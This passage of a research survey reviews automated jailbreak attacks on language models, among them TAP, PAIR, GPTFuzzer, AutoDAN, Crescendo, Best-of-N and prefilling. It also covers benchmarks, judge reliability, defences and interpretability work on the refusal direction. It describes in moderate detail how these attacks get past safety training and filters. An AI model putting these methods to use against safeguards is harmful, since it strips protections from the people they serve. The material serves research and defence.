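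PAIR is the special case of Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) with one new version of the prompt per round and no pruning. "Tree of Attacks: Jailbreaking Black-Box LLMs Automatically" compared the two methods on 50 AdvBench requests, using Vicuna 13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Target | TAP: success rate | TAP: average queries | PAIR: success rate | PAIR: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
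| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

These averages must include failed searches, unlike those in PAIR's own paper, because the last row shows an average of 60 queries for PAIR and no successes. That row also implies that PAIR was limited to 60 queries per request here. TAP ran for up to ten rounds and could send as many as 340 queries if the evaluator discarded none as irrelevant. Mehrotra and colleagues chose the settings so that both methods would query the target a similar number of times, and on the OpenAI models TAP used fewer queries on average. On Claude 3 Opus it used more than twice as many as PAIR, so part of its lead there may come from the extra queries.

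To find out which changes mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding irrelevant prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

A search without branching sends far fewer queries, so the researchers ran that version 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked. Its success rate was still little better than PAIR's 44%. Extra attempts alone therefore do not explain TAP's advantage on this target, and choosing which attempts to continue seems to matter more.

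Discarding irrelevant prompts more than halved the number of queries. It also appeared to raise the success rate, even though it only removes prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that TAP keeps just ten prompts per round, so irrelevant ones can push out all the relevant ones. But the 12-point difference is only six requests out of 50, which could be due to chance. The effect of branching, at 18 requests, is much less likely to be due to chance.

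The researchers also ran TAP against targets protected by Llama Guard, which replaced any reply it classified as unsafe with a refusal. TAP's success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 90% to 84%, while PAIR's fell from 60% to 39%. Because the loop ran against the protected system, it could keep searching until it found a prompt whose reply the judge scored as a jailbreak and Llama Guard did not block.

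GPT-4 judged the replies in all these tests. Mehrotra and colleagues estimate that it wrongly counted 13% of failures as successes and missed no real successes, so the reported success rates are probably somewhat high. They also labelled replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and report similar results.

### GPTFuzzer: changing prompts that people wrote

PAIR and TAP start from a request and invent the wording around it. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a month before PAIR, starts from jailbreaks that people have already written. Its approach comes from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of random or altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing programs often keep a pool of inputs, called seeds, and alter them to make new ones.

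GPTFuzzer starts with templates collected from the internet, each with a blank for any forbidden question. The program picks a template, makes an altered version, inserts a question and sends the result to the target. If a judging model classifies the attack as successful, the new template joins the pool and can be altered again. Otherwise, the program discards it.

The alterations, or mutations, are meant to change a template's text while keeping its meaning the same or similar. Yu and colleagues use two versions of ChatGPT to show why this could work. A template that worked on the older version failed on the newer one, which OpenAI had trained to refuse more reliably. With some text added at the beginning, it worked on both. Training had apparently taught the model to resist a particular prompt but not close variations of it.

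Since some templates are much better than others, the program has to decide how often to return to the good ones. One of the selection rules gives each template a score:

score = r + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the template's average reward so far, N is the total number of rounds, n is the number of times the program has picked this template, and c is a constant. In an invented example, after 100 rounds template A has an average reward of 0.6 from 40 tries and template B has 0.3 from three tries. With c at 1, A scores 1.07 and B scores 1.82, so the program tries B again in case its early results were unlucky. With c at 0.1, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.45, so the program stays with A.

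This rule, known as UCB, finds effective templates quickly, but it can select mostly descendants of one early success, which leaves the pool full of similar templates. To keep the pool more varied, Yu and colleagues developed a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a branching set of options by sampling.

GPTFuzzer makes less use of the target's replies than PAIR does. It uses them to decide which templates to keep, but no attacker model reads them to work out what to change. But its templates can be reused with other questions, which makes them more like GCG's shared suffixes than PAIR's prompts.

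Yu and colleagues report that GPTFuzzer achieved success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when every starting template had failed. Its templates also worked on models the search had not used, with success rates of 90% on Claude 2 and 95% on PaLM-2. PAIR succeeded 4% of the time on Llama 2 and 0% on Claude 2.1. The two teams used different requests and judges, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that PAIR's failures were weak evidence that those models were secure.

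Mehrotra and colleagues object that GPTFuzzer needs successful jailbreaks to start from. This may be consistent with the results from failed templates, because a template that fails on one model may have worked on another, or on an earlier version. GPTFuzzer needed prompts that people had designed as jailbreaks, though not ones that already beat its target. PAIR and TAP also received some help of this kind, through the examples in their attackers' instructions.

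### Two classes and their motives

The terms "prompt-level" and "token-level" come from the introduction to PAIR. Chao and colleagues object to existing prompt-level jailbreaks because people have to write them, which takes time and creativity. Token-level jailbreaks require hundreds of thousands of queries, and people often cannot interpret the results. PAIR is meant to automate prompt-level jailbreaks while keeping them readable.

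The papers' own arguments support only a loose connection between the two classes of attack and the explanations in *Jailbroken*. They don't establish that both classes grew out of those explanations, with one exploiting competing objectives and the other mismatched generalisation, although the dates allow it. GCG followed *Jailbroken* within weeks, in the same month, and the three loops came between September and December.

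The clearest link is to GCG. Zou and colleagues cite *Jailbroken* and Carlini and colleagues' paper for GCG's objective, which is to make the model begin its reply agreeably. They credit the search method to HotFlip and AutoPrompt, both of which predate chat models with safety training. They wanted an automatic method because writing jailbreaks by hand took so much effort, and they thought manually asking for an agreeable opening worked only marginally well.

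Chao and colleagues justify PAIR by its efficiency, its need for only black-box access and its readable prompts. They cite *Jailbroken* among several papers showing that attacks can get past safety training, but don't use its two hypotheses to justify their design. They took the idea of an attacker from social engineering. Still, the attacker's instructions specify an agreeable opening for the target's reply, so PAIR aims for the same first words as GCG. PAIR may have taken this idea from GCG, the main method it was compared with.

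Mehrotra and colleagues discuss *Jailbroken* as a source of explanations that people can use to write new jailbreaks by hand. They wanted an attack that was automatic, black-box and readable. They took the focus on harmful information, the stop-sign example and the guidelines for labelling replies from Wei and colleagues. Yu and colleagues justify GPTFuzzer by arguing that writing prompts by hand is slow, misses weaknesses and cannot keep up with new versions of models. *LLM-Fuzzer*, a later paper by the same four researchers, again starts from the difficulty of writing prompts by hand at scale.

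Wei and colleagues' explanations may still describe why the loops succeed. They had attributed the success of many role-play prompts to competing objectives, and role play produced most of PAIR's successes on Vicuna. But this does not show that their explanation inspired PAIR, because its designers could have learned that role play works from the prompts users had posted.

The two classes differ in what an attack changes, what access it needs and whether people can read the result, but these differences need not go together. Chao and colleagues themselves mention a token-level method that works with black-box access. Mehrotra and colleagues divide the field differently, into hand-written jailbreaks, template-based attacks, automated white-box attacks and automated black-box attacks. They note that most white-box methods produce meaningless text, so some may not. Chao and colleagues say in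 their discussion of PAIR's limitations that they hope to apply more optimisation techniques to prompt-level jailbreaks.

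## 2024: methods that combine the two approaches, and common benchmarks

From October 2023, researchers built attacks that combined features of GCG and PAIR, for example by using gradients to write readable text. By 2024 there were so many methods that several teams released shared sets of requests and judges for comparing them.

### Two attacks named AutoDAN

Two teams independently named their attacks AutoDAN, after "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a family of role-play prompts popular with ChatGPT users. Both attacks keep GCG's objective, which is to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request, but they produce text that would pass a perplexity filter.

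*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. It starts with many reworded versions of one hand-written jailbreak and scores each with GCG's loss, which measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with the target opening. It keeps the best prompts and makes new ones by exchanging sentences between them and having a language model rephrase the results. Unlike GCG, it does not calculate the gradient of the loss.

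On Llama 2 7B Chat, this AutoDAN succeeded on 61% of requests, with an average perplexity of 54, while GCG succeeded on 45%, with an average perplexity of 1,028. The hand-written prompt alone succeeded on only 2%, so the search accounted for most of AutoDAN's success. The starting point also mattered, as a simpler version of the algorithm reached 27% when it started from a plain instruction to answer everything and 42% when it started from the hand-written jailbreak.

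Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in another paper titled *AutoDAN*, kept the gradient and changed the order of the search. GCG edits a string of fixed length, whereas this attack writes its suffix from left to right, as a language model writes text. It scores each candidate for the next token x by

w × log p(target opening | request, suffix so far, x) + log p(x | request, suffix so far)

The first term favours compliance and the second favours readable text, with w setting their relative weight. As in GCG, the program uses gradients to shortlist candidates and then tests them. How much each term affects the choice also depends on the preceding words. After "once upon a", one continuation is far more probable than any other, so the readability term determines the choice. After "the", hundreds of words are plausible, so the program can pick the one that most helps the attack.

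The researchers optimised suffixes on 25 requests and tested them on 25 new ones, with and without a perplexity filter strict enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts. These are the results on Vicuna 7B:

| Method | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96% | 0% |
| GCG with perplexity added to its loss | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN (gradient version) | 88% | 88% |

The AutoDAN suffixes had a perplexity of 12, lower than the median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. A filter would have to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to reduce the attack's success rate below 60%. The difficulty Jain and colleagues had in making GCG evade a filter therefore came from how GCG edits text, not from its use of gradients as such. GCG changes tokens in the middle of a finished string, which tends to spoil the sentence around them. AutoDAN avoids this by writing from left to right.

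Many of the suffixes resembled jailbreaks that people had written, although the program had seen no examples. Some moved the request into a fictional setting or another language, which Zhu and colleagues classed as mismatched generalisation. Others added detailed formatting instructions, which they classed as competing objectives. They based these labels on reading the finished prompts, which is weak evidence about why the prompts worked. The readable suffixes also transferred better. Those optimised on Vicuna alone got GPT-4 to comply with 29% of requests, compared with none for GCG's.

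### Random search and trained generators

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used no gradients in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They wrote a template by hand, sometimes adapting it to the target, and added a suffix. A program then made random changes to the suffix to raise the probability of a chosen opening token such as "Sure". This requires grey-box access, because the attacker must see the target's output probabilities.

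"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" reports a 100% success rate on Anthropic's Claude models, which did not reveal log probabilities. The researchers either reused prompts found on other models or wrote the beginning of Claude's reply, a technique called prefilling. Prefilling needs no search because it supplies the agreeable opening that GCG and PAIR are designed to elicit.

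The random search attack combines a human-written jailbreak with an optimised suffix in one prompt, so a high success rate does not show how much the suffix contributed.

Other teams trained a model to write suffixes, so that the slow search happens once instead of for every request. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, collected successful suffixes throughout GCG's searches, including ones that GCG would not have selected, and trained a language model to produce more like them. This model could write 200 suffixes for a request in four seconds. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write readable suffixes instead.

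In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that AdvPrompter, once trained, needed only about 40 minutes to write prompts for 160 requests. But the prompts succeeded for an average of only 34% of the requests across five open models. The same models answered about 40% of the requests without any attack, so the suffixes apparently made refusal more likely.

### Attacks that need only the replies

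Wei and colleagues had left open whether multi-turn conversations would make jailbreaks more effective. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) tested this with a new attack called Crescendo. The attack opens with a harmless question about the general topic and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps, each referring to the model's previous reply. It therefore depends on the conversation history, unlike PAIR, which sends every prompt in a fresh conversation. On GPT-4, an automated version achieved success rates 29% to 61% higher than the other methods compared.

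*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method than any of these. It randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request, keeping it understandable, and sends new versions until a judge classifies a reply as harmful, up to a limit of 10,000. No attacker model reads the replies, and failed attempts don't influence later ones.

With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered attempt per request had succeeded on 0.6% on Claude, or one request in 159. With 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 41% on Claude and 50% on GPT-4o, where the attempts cost $9.

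A prompt that worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the particular changes matter little and that the attack succeeds by adding variety to the input of a model whose output is already random. With 500 attempts per request, the altered text succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resampling the original wording, depending on the model. Resampling the original wording at a temperature of zero achieved almost nothing.

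Best-of-N can also be combined with other attacks. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it needed 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate by itself, but only 274 when a long series of example exchanges preceded the request.

| Method | What it varies | Signal | Access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, genetic | Whole readable prompts | Probability of an agreeable opening | White-box in the tests, but without gradients | About 12 minutes of computing per request |
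| AutoDAN, gradient | Tokens, from left to right | Gradients, the same probability, and readability | White-box | Hundreds of optimisation steps |
| Random search | Suffix after a hand-written template | Probability of a token such as "Sure" | Grey-box | Queries |
| AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter | Suffix written by a trained model | Used during training only | White-box for training | One training run |
| Crescendo | Successive messages in a conversation | Text of the replies | Black-box | Conversation turns |
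| Best-of-N | Spelling and capitalisation | A verdict that ends the search | Black-box | Up to 10,000 queries |

The methods in the table do not divide neatly into two families. The genetic AutoDAN is a prompt-level attack guided by a token-level loss. The gradient AutoDAN works at the token level, but its output reads like that of a prompt-level attack. Best-of-N needs the same access as PAIR but makes changes smaller than a word.

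### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Best-of-N succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. These rates don't fit the assumption that every request has the same chance p of success per attempt. By the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, the 41% rate would imply a p of about 0.5%, and the attack should have succeeded on practically every request within 1,000 attempts.

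Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described their results better:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

A curve of this form through the two reported rates for Claude has *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28. The table compares this curve with the assumption of a single *p*.

| Attempts per request | Same p for every request | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 78% |

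Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examined the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and showed that both formulas can be right. They found that individual requests followed the first formula. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because requests differ enormously in difficulty.

An invented example with three equally common kinds of request shows the effect:

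| Attempts | Easy (p = 10%) | Hard (p = 0.1%) | Very hard (p = 0.001%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0% | 22% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |

Each kind of request goes from nearly never succeeding to nearly always succeeding over about a hundredfold increase in attempts. This rise happens at different numbers of attempts for different kinds of request, so the average success rate climbs slowly and steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that an exact power law with exponent b requires the number of requests with a success chance near p on a single attempt to grow in proportion to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. With b at 0.28, very hard requests are common.

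This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attack eventually worked on every request, and without very hard requests to slow the average down, the success rate rose faster than any power law.

A developer can use these regularities to estimate the risk from an attacker who can make more attempts than its own testers. Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how the chance of success varies across requests, and used that to calculate how the success rate rises with more attempts. They predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 with an average error of less than two points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

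They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on how many attempts each one gets. On GPT-4.1 mini, Best-of-N's random changes did worse than the ADV-LLM attack with one attempt each, but better with 15.

Extrapolating much further is risky. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the relationship is not a true power law, because the exponent drifts as attempts increase. In his model, the distribution of request difficulty has fewer extremely hard cases than a power law needs, so the failure rate eventually falls faster than a power law predicts. This would fit the results of Hughes and colleagues, whose forecasts of attack success were consistently too low for the models on which the attack worked best. Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to their embeddings, which an attacker using a chat window cannot do. His result gives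 reason to doubt long-range forecasts for commercial models, but it does not provide a better way to make them.

All of these formulas assume that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation must come from a random change to the prompt or from randomness in the target or its defences. If an attack sends a fixed prompt to a model that always gives the same reply, a thousand attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

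### Common requests and judges

By early 2024, papers were reporting success rates based on different requests, judges and limits on reply length. Three benchmarks were meant to standardise these choices.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) released *HarmBench*, a benchmark with 510 harmful requests and a version of Llama 2 13B trained to classify replies. They used it to compare 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. No attack worked well on every model, and no defence stopped every attack. Larger models within a family were not noticeably harder to attack. An attack's measured success rate could change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the target model generated before the reply was classified, a number that earlier papers had often not reported.

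JailbreakBench, from a team that included PAIR's lead author, has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. The harmless ones expose defences that work by refusing too much. It also has a public archive of the prompts each attack found, so that anyone can rerun them. Andriushchenko and colleagues released their prompts in the archive's format.

StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, has 313 requests. It combines the judge's verdict on refusal with the ratings for being specific and convincing, all converted to numbers between 0 and 1:

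score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Suppose a model gives a vague answer instead of refusing, and the answer is rated 0.25 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing. A check for refusal phrases would count this as a full success, while StrongREJECT would score it 0.375. This difference helps explain the low scores that Souly and colleagues reported for most jailbreaks.

Results on the same benchmark are not necessarily comparable, because studies can allow different numbers of attempts. Hughes and colleagues took their 159 requests from HarmBench but allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each. The choice of requests can matter as much. When Chu and colleagues assembled 160 questions from 16 categories that AI companies' policies restrict, nine models answered an average of 42% of them with no attack. The figure was 3% for illegal activities and 94% for questions about disclosing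 the use of AI, so an attack could score well in the latter category without having any effect.

### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT measures whether an answer looks useful, but a judge may be unable to tell whether instructions for something dangerous are correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbreaking the models and marking their answers. The jailbreak tax is the drop in accuracy from the same model before refusal training.

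All eight jailbreaks tested could get past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. The loss varied greatly between jailbreaks. In the 2026 tests on Anthropic's models, the losses were smaller for stronger models and for tasks that mainly need recall.

An attack that heavily rewrites a request may succeed more often than another attack but obtain lower-quality answers, so success rates alone cannot show which attack is more dangerous.

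### How far to trust a model judge

Benchmarks replaced lists of refusal phrases with trained classifiers and language models, which make different errors. Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 replies by hand and found that a phrase list overstated success by 9% to 15%, depending on the model. The list was nearly as accurate as their best GPT-4 judge, but they stress that it has to suit the way a particular model refuses. Tan and colleagues later found much larger gaps, of about 30 points, on other models.

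Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judges overrate the muddled replies to nonsense suffixes, but results from Liu and colleagues support this only partly. When Liu and colleagues used a language model instead of a phrase list to judge success, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell by 10 percentage points and that of their readable AutoDAN prompts fell by 6. On Guanaco, the readable prompts lost more, at 5 points against less than 1 for GCG, so any bias seems to depend on the target model.

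Even purpose-built judges can be fragile. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of harmful replies, not their substance, and the share that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. Some judges missed every harmful reply that had been deliberately altered to deceive them. Given these results and the wide gaps between judges in Gao's 2026 comparison, readers can infer very little about accuracy from the words "judged by a language model".

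Best-of-N can make 10,000 attempts at a single request. Over that many attempts, even a judge that wrongly accepts one harmless reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of recording a false success, so Hughes and colleagues read every reply the judge had flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete, so their rates include some answers that StrongREJECT would score lower. The search had already stopped at the flagged reply, so when they rejected that reply, some requests counted as failures after far fewer than 10,000 attempts. This produced an artificial plateau in the results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

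Biroli addressed the problem by repeating his analysis of two models, first with a second judge and then counting only replies that both judges labelled harmful. His predictions held both times. Requiring agreement removes errors that only one judge makes, but both judges can make the same mistake. The PAIR paper had also found, when ​selecting a judge, that judges that raise few false alarms tend to miss many successful jailbreaks.

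### Seventeen attacks and eight defences

The broadest comparison of the two classes under defences is a study by Chu and colleagues, published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2025. They ran 17 attacks on nine models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The eight defences included a perplexity filter, three versions of Llama Guard, a reminder to behave responsibly, and Prompt-Guard, Meta's small classifier for detecting jailbreak prompts. The table gives average success rates with no defence, with Prompt-Guard alone, and with all eight together. GCG, COLD and AutoDAN need white-box access, so their averages cover only the five open models.

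| Attack | No defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, genetic | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| COLD | 45% | 39% | 17% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 19% |

Random search was the most successful of the 17 attacks when there was no defence, but one small filter stopped it completely. The same filter lowered the success rates of PAIR and TAP by only a few points, and both still succeeded on more than 15% of requests with all eight defences in place. These results appear to favour prompt-level attacks over suffix optimisation.

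The other rows do not fit that reading. The genetic AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer both produce readable prompts, and their success rates both fell to zero. COLD uses gradients, like GCG, but aims for fluent text, and it held up about as well as PAIR. Chu and colleagues put GCG, COLD, PAIR and TAP in one group because each improves its prompts in response to specific feedback. They put random search, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer in another because each starts from jailbreaks that people wrote. These groups do not follow the division between token and prompt attacks.

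Their explanation is that attacks built on the same few templates produce similar prompts, which a classifier can learn to recognise. This fits the first three rows well. GCG uses no template, but it produces gibberish that a perplexity filter can easily detect, and that filter alone cut it to 9%. The surviving attacks all produce varied, natural text, whether they use a gradient or a language model to generate it.

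The 16% and 19% figures do not establish that PAIR and TAP could get seriously harmful answers past eight defences. The undefended models had answered 42% of these questions with no attack, so some of the answers still obtained despite the defences may have been to mild questions that nobody had tried hard to block.

Random search could still work against a defended model despite the 0% result. Prompt-Guard detected a template that its designers could have seen in public, and an attacker who knew about the filter could write a new one. Testing whether the new template works would require an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker designs the attack against the defence.

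Chu and colleagues also tested transfer by sending the prompts that each attack had found on Vicuna to the other eight models. PAIR's prompts succeeded 40% of the time, the same rate as with no attack. Random search's prompts succeeded 63% of the time, the highest rate of any method, probably because its template suited many models. Reusing a template made random search easy to block but also easy to transfer between undefended models.

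The researchers also repeated the black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks for seven months. After OpenAI switched to a new version in February 2024, every attack except PAIR became less effective. The effectiveness of hand-written prompts fell most. TAP and GPTFuzzer stayed fairly stable, even though GPTFuzzer starts from those same prompts.

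## 2024 to 2026: what later experiments say about the explanations

Wei and colleagues had to infer the causes of jailbreaks from what models wrote, because they could not examine GPT-4 or Claude internally. From 2024, other researchers turned to open models, comparing them before and after fine-tuning and studying their activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. This work made the competing objectives hypothesis more specific and gave it some support. It produced less evidence on mismatched generalisation, and some of that evidence fits competing objectives just as well.

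### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base versions, which had only been through pretraining. They used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in an answer, they gave both versions the request and the answer so far, then measured how much their probabilities for the next token differed:

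D = Σ p_chat(token) × log(p_chat(token) / p_base(token))

This quantity, the KL divergence D, is zero when the two versions agree exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat version opens its reply with a refusal 97% of the time and the base version 10% of the time. D is then about 2.1. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the chat version might give the obvious next word a probability of 0.95 and the base version 0.97. D is then about 0.006, so the two will continue in nearly the same way.

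The real models followed this pattern, with a much higher D in the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. D reflects all the fine-tuning that turned the base models into chat models, not only the safety training, but other tests connect the pattern to refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests. When the researchers made the base version begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, although it had no safety training. When they started the chat version's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful content 42.1% of the time.

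Qi and colleagues think that ordinary training methods encourage this. People who write example replies do not write ones that start to comply and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on replies the model produces itself, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that training would penalise. The chance of a harmful answer is the chance of its opening multiplied by the chance of the rest given that opening, so training can bring it close to zero by making only the opening unlikely. Prefix injection, GCG and prefilling all make the opening likely again, and the rest is still likely to follow. This would also explain attacks that sample many replies with unusual settings, since one reply may by chance not open with a refusal.

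### Training a model to stop partway through an answer

If the safety training is too shallow, training at greater depth should help. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse immediately, and half the time after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier replies, to keep its other behaviour the same. The table shows the success rates of three kinds of attack, as judged by GPT-4.

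| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, a second set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became only slightly less helpful, and its replies beat an older OpenAI model's in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%. Since half of the new safety training was ordinary refusals, depth may not account for all of the improvement. However, the chat and base versions now differed much more in the later tokens of harmful answers, as the researchers intended.

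The same paper also tested whether protecting the first few tokens of an answer preserves safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the fine-tuning included a penalty for changing token probabilities, applied mainly to the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%. This model's safety training therefore seems to act mostly on the first few tokens of its answers.

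Qi and colleagues' measurements narrow the competing objectives hypothesis. They suggest that safety training strongly affects the first step of prefix injection, the agreeable opening, but has little effect on the second, continuing to an answer. Once the reply has begun agreeably, the goal of continuing the text plausibly has almost no competition from the safety goal.

The remedy's success also makes the two hypotheses harder to tell apart. Adding suitable examples to the training data nearly stopped prefilling attacks without making the model much less helpful, so a gap in that data explains the failure at least as well as an unavoidable conflict between goals does. Classing prefilling as mismatched generalisation, as Peláez-González and colleagues do, therefore looks reasonable.

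Later training methods also affected more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with direct preference optimisation, a common method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The staged method suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as direct preference optimisation did, averaged across three models. Prefilling attacks also became less effective.

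A model may continue a harmful reply even when its activations contain the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of replies and examined the activations there. Those activations distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the replies got longer. Activations at the reply's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal.

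### The refusal direction

A model's activations at one token and layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for harmful and harmless requests separately, and took the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction. They found a suitable direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

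Erasing this direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous. The direction therefore influences refusal and is more than a by-product of it. Erasing it had little effect on the models' scores on most tests of other abilities, so refusal seems to be fairly separate from those abilities.

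Some of the paper's results are weaker than its title suggests. Llama 2 7B has a default system prompt that includes safety guidelines. After the researchers removed the direction, the model gave harmful answers to only 22.6% of requests with that prompt, compared with 79.9% without it. The researchers also say they do not know what the direction represents, and that it could be closer to "harm" or "danger" than to refusal.

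Arditi and colleagues then used the refusal direction to study an optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests unaltered, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The activations pointed strongly in the refusal direction for the unaltered requests and for those with random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests.

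Arditi and colleagues traced part of this effect to attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the text of the request. When the optimised suffix was added, they drew more on the suffix and their contribution fell. Meaningless text may therefore stop a refusal because less information about the request reaches the point where the model begins its reply. But the experiment covers one suffix on one small model, and the researchers do not claim to have explained suffixes in general.

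### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for refusal directions instead of taking the difference between two averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another. Any weighted sum of the directions in a set also controlled refusal, as long as no weight was negative.

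Removing one direction can weaken another in later layers even when the two are at right angles, so five such directions may not be five separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either of two directions must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and several directions passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once had a larger effect, which suggests that they do not all represent the same thing.

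The team also tested whether text alone could affect such a direction, by adding a term to GCG's loss that rewarded weakening one of the independent directions. The resulting suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so attackers can reach at least one of the additional mechanisms through a prompt. However, the search used the same target replies for every direction, so it may have missed others.

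Models decline requests for many reasons, which further complicates the explanations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these refusals typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The main difference was in the wording, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

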